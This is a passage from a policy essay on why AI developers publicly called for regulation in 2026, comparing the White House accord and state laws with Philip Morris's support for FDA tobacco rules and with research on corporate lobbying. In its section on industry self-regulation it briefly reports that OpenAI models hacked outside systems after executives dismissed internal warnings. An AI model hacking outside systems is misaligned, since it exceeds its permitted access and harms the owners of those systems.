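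Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Refusing to sign would have made Amodei look unwilling to accept even a mild commitment, but his signature helped the White House present the problem as solved.

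### From the accord to December

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The companies called for limits again on November 30, when Amodei published his plan for a federal law and Altman and Brockman published their memo on limiting superintelligence.

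The same day, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". That week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that there was "no path forward without regulation".

VandeHei and Allen presented all this as the industry begging the government to stop it. That description fits Amodei, who proposed a law with a government veto, and partly fits OpenAI. It does not fit Hassabis or Suleyman very well, because neither man named a bill, a duty or a penalty in those remarks, and almost any company could agree that people should stay in control. Musk's support in September was similarly general. So the number of executives who spoke out is less impressive than it looks.

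By December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". Democrats did well in the elections, which may change that. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump could still veto a bill, and the companies, like the parties, disagree over state laws.

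### Binding law in three states

California's SB 53 has imposed legal duties on frontier developers since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

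New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same revenue threshold. The trade publication The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* that the state has already opened registration for the developers the law covers. They will have 72 hours to report a serious incident.

| | In force | Published safety plan | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audit | Highest fine for a first violation |
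|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | None | Yes, but with no set schedule | None |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | 15 days | No | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes | 72 hours | No | $1 million |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers there will need an independent audit every year. No state had required this before, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois will thus legally require the outside scrutiny that the accord only promises.

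Under SB 53, as under the accord, each company largely writes its own safety plan. But SB 53 requires the company to publish the plan, and the attorney general can sue if the company does not follow it. Outsiders can also compare the companies' plans and object to any they consider too weak.

The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. A large developer probably has more to fear from a public finding that it broke its word. The California and New York laws are also much weaker than Amodei's November plan because they do not let officials hold back a dangerous model. But they have been enacted, while the Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws in exchange for powers that Congress has still not created.

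### Fixed costs and small companies

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that testing, audits and evaluators are fixed costs "that big labs can absorb", especially a lab whose product is a single family of models. He said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building for themselves.

He was relying on the general argument, which Macedoni and Weinberger also make, that fixed compliance costs drive out small firms. That argument is sound, but it does not apply to this proposal. Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, OpenAI would exempt start-ups and small developers, and the state laws reserve most of their duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. None of these would require an embedded evaluator at a hospital that adapts a small model to sort its letters.

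Sacks has a better case about developers that have only just become large. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but 0.1% for one with revenue of $50 billion. A company approaching the threshold might hold back its growth to stay exempt. Legislators could avoid this by phasing in the duties as revenue rises. Not all of Amodei's proposals impose fixed costs. His 60-to-90-day wait, for example, would probably hurt the leading developer most.

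The exemptions also create a risk. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and modify until few safeguards remain. A revenue threshold addresses the charge of regulatory capture by exempting such models. If small models become dangerous enough, legislators will have to either cover them, which would prove Sacks right about the costs, or accept the danger.

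### Old laws or new ones

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that the common purpose of the companies' requests is to escape the laws that already apply to them. She lists their requests for a ban on state enforcement, a new agency that regulates only AI, and immunity from antitrust law.

She offers three explanations. Technology investors grew used to special treatment after Section 230 shielded websites from most lawsuits over what users post. People who are good at forecasting risks do not necessarily know much about law. And immunity could be worth trillions of dollars.

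Teachout treats the companies as a single group, although they want different things. Her complaint about state laws fits OpenAI, which has asked for preemption since 2025, but not Anthropic. Anthropic opposed a ban on state enforcement in 2025 and, two months after her article, asked for a federal law that would allow stricter state rules and lawsuits.

The antitrust charge is more accurate. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to develop models more slowly looks much like that. Amodei proposed such an agreement in September. Teachout replies that companies can share safety information without any immunity, and fears that a permitted cartel would use its combined power against regulators and courts. Her reply is reasonable, but companies that wanted to pause together would need to do more than share information. A statute that set the pace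 would avoid the problem, since obeying the law is not collusion. Amodei asked for a statute in November.

Teachout would rather strengthen existing law. She wants to make it easier for individuals and whistleblowers to sue, and to have many separate enforcers, including state attorneys general, so that an industry that captures the federal regulator would still face others. This was the best argument made that autumn for keeping state laws, and it does not depend on the companies' motives. By her standard the state laws are still rather weak, because neither California nor New York lets individuals sue over violations.

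Teachout is less convincing when she argues that the fear of lawsuits already stops companies from building dangerous products. If a company tells investors about a catastrophic risk, she writes, they will not invest, and the company will not build the product. But almost immediately afterward, Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports, and investors bought $81 billion of its shares. Teachout could answer that investors were calm because courts and legislators have weakened liability, which is part of her complaint.

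Even strong liability has a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion risks causing $5 trillion in damage. It could lose at most a fifth of that amount in a lawsuit, so it has too little reason to be careful, and the worst disasters that the companies describe would leave nobody to sue. Governments therefore have a reason to inspect models before release as well as allow lawsuits afterward. Teachout accepts that expert agencies can help and would add new safety laws to the old ones, but she objects to giving up the old laws in exchange for new ones.

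Both sides argue from earlier industries, and each tends to pick examples that suit its case. Amodei has compared his plan to aircraft safety rules and bank supervision, where officials inspect before anything goes wrong. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed inspections modeled on those for nuclear energy. Teachout uses Section 230 as a warning, and cars and medicines as evidence that lawsuits make products safer. Medicines also support Amodei's plan, because American drug companies need a regulator's approval before they sell a drug and can still be sued over it.

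### Who should write the rules

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, published his objection at Brookings in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which is concerned with making AI labs take decisions in the public interest. The point in his title is hard to dispute as an answer to the accord, because the companies wrote the controls the accord relies on and choose who checks them. On the day they signed it, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had staff who noticed the problem, which is roughly what the accord's internal team is for, but no one who could make the executives listen.

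Wheeler's point is weaker as an answer to the companies' own proposals, because OpenAI and Anthropic also say that voluntary measures are not enough. It still applies to OpenAI's blueprint, which lets the developer make the final decision on a release.

In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Two weeks later, the accord's signatories agreed to meet and set safety standards among themselves, which came close to what Noah had warned against.

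A coalition of campaign groups with the same worry wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and others asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states can exceed. Amodei's November plan comes close to meeting all three demands. OpenAI's June blueprint meets the demand for audits but not the one about states.

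Government officials would still need the companies' help to write good standards, because the companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models. The Montreal Protocol's technical panels dealt with a similar problem by drawing on engineers from rival firms and from the industry's customers. AI has fewer experts who do not work for a company that sells it.

### Whether the appeals won deference

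Most Americans share the companies' worry about how fast AI is developing. In an AP-NORC poll published in October (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

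The summer's hacking incidents could have produced the same answers, so these numbers do not show that people were following the executives' advice. Someone can also believe Altman's warning without wanting him to help write the law. Public worry made the companies' calls for regulation more popular, but it may have come partly from distrust of the companies.

Legislators seem to have responded more to insiders than to chief executives. IAPP, citing people who knew about the negotiations, reported that the bipartisan Senate bill was largely a response to an Anthropic researcher's resignation. The campaign groups also based their letter to senators on the summer's incidents and on whistleblowers, and said AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". They agreed with Amodei about the danger but did not treat him as an authority on what to do. Frances Haugen had a similar advantage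 over Zuckerberg in 2021 because she had left Facebook and had nothing to sell.

In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, from CBS News, reported that the commission wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, from Axios, reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but the commission is using a long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices, which supports Teachout's claim that existing law can reach AI companies. That power could also give the accord some legal force, because a company that tells customers about safeguards it does not have may be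 deceiving them.

In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. They treat the executives' warnings as credible, since people rarely exaggerate the faults of their own product, but consider the executives unfit to manage the danger.

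The suit may fail, but it has made warnings about catastrophe legally riskier, and a company's lawyers now have a good reason to tell its chief executive to say less. Amodei, Altman and Brockman published their November 30 statements 18 days after the nonprofits sued. Those statements are therefore slightly better evidence of sincerity than anything the three men said in September, when the legal risk was lower.

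Cryptographers responded to Anthropic with more respect. On November 30 the company disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but experts were worried enough to form an emergency group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Cryptographers could examine the mathematics themselves, so they did not have to decide whether to trust Anthropic's motives.

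## What the tobacco case and studies of many firms add

DuPont, BP, Facebook, OpenAI and Anthropic all asked for regulation in public and drew a lot of attention by doing so. They are a poor sample because they leave out companies that asked quietly, companies that legislators ignored, and companies that would have welcomed a law but never said so.

The distortion can be large. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 companies call for regulation and 20 later reverse their position. Reporters and historians like stories about hypocrisy, so they write about half of the companies that reversed but only one in 20 of those that didn't. Readers then know of 14 companies, 10 of which reversed, and would conclude that about 70% of such companies reverse, when the true figure is 20%. The bias could also run the other way if companies are good at publicizing the promises they kept.

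Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, is useful to study because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release more than 14 million internal documents. Researchers can compare what the company's managers told each other with what they told Congress. Few other companies that asked for regulation have left so much evidence of their reasons. But Philip Morris is also famous, so adding it does not correct the sample's bias toward famous companies.

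### Why Philip Morris wanted the FDA

In 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes as devices that deliver nicotine. Philip Morris and other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Three weeks before the ruling, Philip Morris had announced that it was open to some regulation. PR Watch's *Is Philip Morris Driving the FDA Regulation Train?* dates the company's internal planning for FDA rules to 1999, when it was still fighting the agency in court.

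The 1990s had gone badly for Philip Morris. Tobacco executives swore to Congress in 1994 that cigarettes were not addictive, and in 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009) notes that Philip Morris fell from second place in Fortune's ranking of admired companies in 1990 to 147th in 1997. The company lost $83.2 billion in market value in 1998 and 1999.

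McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched the company's documents to learn why it supported regulation. They concluded that this support was part of a wider effort to repair the company's image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company also hoped regulation would help it in court.

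A company legal paper from 1998 described a division of responsibility in which adults would accept the inherent risks of smoking, while the government would make sure that manufacturers did not add to those risks and would keep consumers informed. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, interpret this as a plan to shift liability away from cigarette companies. If they are right, this is an unusually clear example of a company asking for regulation to pass the blame to the government.

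Managers also thought regulation was coming anyway. According to documents Barker cites, they considered it "better to act now", with Republicans in control of Congress, than to risk harsher rules from Democrats later. The oil companies that came to support methane rules reasoned similarly.

### The terms and the 2009 law

Philip Morris wanted federal law to block some damages claims under state law. When a draft bill in 2000 left this out, the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, told congressional staff that it would do everything in its power to kill the bill. The company also publicly criticized two early bills while privately gathering votes for them, because it didn't want to appear to be dictating terms to Congress. People usually suspect companies that call for regulation of doing the opposite, praising a bill in public and undermining it in private.

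Health groups rejected the early bills as shams, so the company had to negotiate with them. Congress passed the result, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, in June 2009.

| Subject | What the law did | Effect on Philip Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Let the FDA lower nicotine, but not to zero, and forbade it to ban cigarettes | Protected the main business |
| New products | Required FDA approval, with an exemption for products on sale by February 15, 2007 | Protected established brands such as Marlboro |
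| Flavors | Banned flavors such as strawberry and chocolate but exempted menthol | Small cost |
| Marketing | Restricted marketing to young people and let states and cities go further | A cost, but probably a larger one for less familiar brands |
| Lawsuits | Left state product liability law in place | Denied the protection it had demanded in 2000 |
| Fees | Made tobacco companies pay for the FDA's work according to market share | A large bill, since it had about half of the cigarette market |

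The company made a real concession in accepting the law's treatment of lawsuits, comparable to BP's acceptance of a fuel standard alongside Washington State's carbon market. The rule on new products looks much more like the control over entry that Stigler described, because it let a company with the best-selling brand keep selling it but required a newcomer to get the FDA's permission.

The law also set up a 12-member scientific advisory committee, which includes three nonvoting representatives of manufacturers and growers. Glantz and colleagues objected strongly to giving the industry these seats because a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, had found in 2006 that Philip Morris and other companies broke racketeering law. Her ruling described how the industry had used its seats on an earlier government working group to learn what officials were planning and to hold back research on the health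 effects of smoking.

On May 22, 2009, an appeals court unanimously upheld Kessler's decision that Philip Morris had deceived the public. Three weeks later, Congress passed the law, which gave the company many of the terms it wanted. Legislators needed the company's support, or thought they did, because Republicans had been reluctant when the basic bargain was struck. Glantz and colleagues argue that the 2008 election had made a stronger law possible and that health groups failed to notice, which is plausible but hard to test.

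### What happened to competitors

Philip Morris had 50.4% of the American cigarette market at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Most of its smaller competitors opposed the law. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called it "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. The complaint made sense, because limits on advertising make it harder for any brand to win customers from the leader.

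The competitors also challenged the new law in court. The US government's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2009) lists R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and four other companies as plaintiffs, but not Philip Morris.

Philip Morris's lead did not grow much afterward. Ten years later it still sold about half of American cigarettes, and Reynolds had bought Lorillard in 2015. The law may have protected a share that would otherwise have shrunk, or the competitors may have exaggerated the danger. It is difficult to tell which without a similar market that had no such law for comparison.

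A commercial motive also doesn't make the law a bad one. About 21% of American adults smoked in 2009, and about 11% did in 2023. Taxes, e-cigarettes and a decline that began in the 1960s all contributed, so the law can be responsible for only part of the drop. Its critics were right that it would lead to years of litigation. As *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts, an appeals court struck down the FDA's first picture warnings in 2012, the agency issued new ones in 2020, and further lawsuits delayed those.

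### Whether the company's standing recovered

Philip Morris failed to convince many of its own employees of its new account of itself. *What Is Our Story?* (McDaniel and Malone, 2015) describes how, from 1999, the company taught its staff to present it as responsible and willing to listen to critics. In a 1998 survey, employees had given an average rating of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 to the statement that they could believe senior management. After a year of the new message, most respondents to another company survey still did not think that managers and employees had fully accepted it. When the company tested an advertisement explaining that light cigarettes were no safer than others, one employee asked, "Why are you trying to get rid of our customers?"

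Some employees took the message more seriously than their managers did. The company invited ideas for reducing smoking by young people, received about 200, and gave awards for three, all of them educational. In 2001 it rejected a proposal to support a national minimum smoking age of 21. Its parent company, by then renamed Altria, began supporting that policy in 2018, and Congress adopted it the next year.

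Philip Morris's support for the FDA weakened when the agency's decisions began to cost the company money. In 2015 it joined Reynolds and Lorillard in suing the agency over whether a changed label or package size needed approval. Philip Morris had stayed out of the lawsuit against the first picture warnings, but it sued over the second set in 2020. Altria also opposed the ban on menthol cigarettes that the FDA proposed in 2022.

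Altria's handling of e-cigarettes did more damage. In October 2018 it told the FDA, the agency Philip Morris had spent nine years asking Congress to empower, that e-cigarettes with prefilled pods were contributing to a rise in teenage vaping. It said it would take its own off the market. Two months later it paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul, which dominated the market for those products. In February 2019 Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner, wrote to Altria that the purchase appeared to contradict its commitments.

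The courts and the World Health Organization also distrusted the tobacco companies. Kessler's ruling required Altria and other companies to publish statements, starting in November 2017, admitting among other things that they had designed cigarettes to be more addictive. Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States and separated from Altria in 2008, was still planning in 2014 to become a "trusted and indispensable partner" on tobacco policy, according to *Heated tobacco products*. In 2017 it paid for a new foundation to end smoking, but the World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation and told governments to refuse too.

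Regular opinion polls would be better evidence of what the public thought. But regulators, judges and health officials, whose deference would have mattered most, continued to treat the company as an opponent. Cigarettes are an extreme case because they kill many of the people who use them as intended, so a manufacturer can hardly gain a reputation for protecting its customers while it still sells cigarettes. A company whose product is useful and can be made safer has a better chance of gaining that reputation.

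### Firms whose competitors would suffer more

Philip Morris was one company with one dominant brand. Kennard asks whether an advantage over competitors explains support for regulation across thousands of firms. Her answer begins with a model of two companies that sell the same product, where a climate rule raises both companies' costs but not equally. In a simplified form of her equation, each company's profit is

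profit = (A + rival's cost increase − 2 × own cost increase)² / 9,

where A measures how large the market is compared with the ordinary cost of production. Set A at 30, so that each company earns 100 before the rule.

| Own cost increase | Rival's cost increase | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 114 | 59 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 87 | 69 |

The company gains only if its rival's costs rise by more than twice as much as its own. In the last row, its costs rise less than its rival's, but it still loses money. This explains why a firm that is somewhat cleaner than its competitors may oppose a climate law.

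Kennard tested the idea on a bill to create a national market in carbon permits, which the House of Representatives passed in June 2009 and the Senate never voted on. She started from 8,216 listed American companies in 276 industries. She counted a company as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To estimate how much the bill would cost a company's competitors, she measured how many were in places that relied heavily on coal for electricity and how many were in places with coal reserves. Missing data reduced the samples to 2,722 companies for one of these measures and 531 for the other.

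Companies whose competitors faced higher costs were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in competitors' costs, a fairly large but not extreme difference, raised the chance of support by about 70% relative to the usual rate. That rate was low because most companies never took a position. If it had been 2 in 100, the increase would have brought it to between 3 and 4 in 100. Whether a company was itself in a coal-dependent area made little difference.

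Kennard warns that these results are purely correlational. Companies with competitors in coal country may differ from others in ways she could not measure, such as the politics of their customers and staff. Her method also records a company's position at one time, so it can miss later changes. Caterpillar and ConocoPhillips, for example, belonged to the business coalition whose proposals the bill followed, but left in February 2010 while the bill was stuck in the Senate. A company that praised the bill while lobbying to weaken it would also still count as a supporter.

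One of her examples is useful for judging motives. In 2004 Colorado's voters required utilities to use more renewable energy, over the objections of Xcel Energy, the state's largest utility. Xcel found that the rule burdened competitors with older gas plants more than it burdened Xcel, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one. Xcel acted for commercial reasons, but it was still a powerful ally for people who wanted more renewable energy in Colorado.

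Legislators often give free permits or subsidies to the companies a climate law would hurt most, hoping to reduce opposition. In Kennard's model, this help narrows the gap between competitors, so the cleaner company has less to gain from the law and lobbies less for it. The result can be a weaker rule than if the legislature had offered no help.

### Support, hedging and silence

A company's expected gain or loss is only half of the explanation in Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*. The other half is how much pressure for regulation the company thinks it faces. The two together give four typical strategies:

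| | Little pressure for regulation | Strong pressure for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The company expects to lose | Oppose it | Hedge: accept some regulation and try to keep the cost down |
| The company expects to gain | Stay out of the debate | Support it |

Meckling applied this scheme to the companies that tried to influence the European Union's emissions trading system, and concluded that hedging was becoming more common. Philip Morris in 2000 fits the description of a hedger well, as does DuPont in 1986, when it proposed a freeze on CFCs because it expected something worse. A hedger is likely to lose interest once the pressure lifts, while a company that gains from the rule has reason to defend it for as long as the gain lasts.

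The scheme is better at sorting past cases than at predicting new ones because it depends on how much pressure managers felt, which outsiders usually infer from what the company did. OpenAI could be a hedger, if its leaders thought in September 2026 that a law was coming, or a supporter, if they expected to gain from a single national standard, and its public statements are consistent with either.

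Famous cases leave out companies that would benefit from a rule but say nothing, because campaigning for a law with no chance of passing costs money and annoys their business partners. Some of these companies even oppose the rule. *Breaking ranks* uses the term "strategic opposition" for companies that take a position against environmental policy because of the other companies in their business coalition. A count of public supporters therefore misses some companies that want a rule, and a list of opponents may include a few of them.

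### Voluntary action and public demand for a law

Many companies that ask for regulation also promise to act without it, as the AI developers did in the White House accord. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether such promises make people less interested in a law. Their experiments measured how voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programs.

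Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The activists' response is the most surprising, since one might expect them to be hard to satisfy.

This suggests that the accord could do more to weaken demand for AI legislation than Anthropic's separate promises, because nearly all the leading American developers signed it. But the experiments were about the environment, and participants responded only to descriptions of programs, with no lobbyists or news coverage to influence them afterward. The experiments also don't show whether the participants were making a mistake, since it is sensible to want less regulation if a voluntary program solves most of a problem cheaply.

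In other experiments, announcements that companies had changed their practices sometimes had the opposite effect and increased public support for legislation, and people's politics affected how they responded. An announcement may persuade people that a problem is under control or alert them that it exists. A company that acts first and says clearly that its measures are inadequate, as Amodei did when he called the accord "a start", might avoid weakening the case for a law. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues do not test that combination.

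They also measured support for rules rather than trust in the company asking for them. Researchers could test trust fairly simply by telling some participants that a company had called for a law, others that it had opposed the law, and a third group nothing. They could then ask everyone how much weight to give the company's advice on a different law that would cost it money. The answers would still be first impressions formed in a few minutes, whereas regulators and health officials had nearly 20 years to compare Philip Morris's conduct with its call for regulation.

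### Counting AI lobbying

Research on AI companies' lobbying is at an earlier stage and consists mostly of totals. OpenSecrets, which compiles American disclosure records, counted 648 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Both companies still spent far less than Meta, although these figures leave out donations to political groups.

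The disclosure forms name the bills a company lobbied on but not which side it took, so Kennard had to combine them with public statements. That method would work poorly for AI, where a company may support a bill in general while trying to remove its most important provision. OpenAI's rising spending is equally consistent with a campaign for a strict law or a weak one.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps in the records. For a study published in 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems legislators discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. A public call for regulation can serve as both. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would leave AI with weak rules or none, whereas David Sacks charged that Anthropic's influence would produce rules too heavy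 for small firms. Seventeen people's opinions cannot establish how much influence the companies have, but they suggest that specialists were concerned about a different kind of regulatory capture from the one that dominated the argument in 2026.
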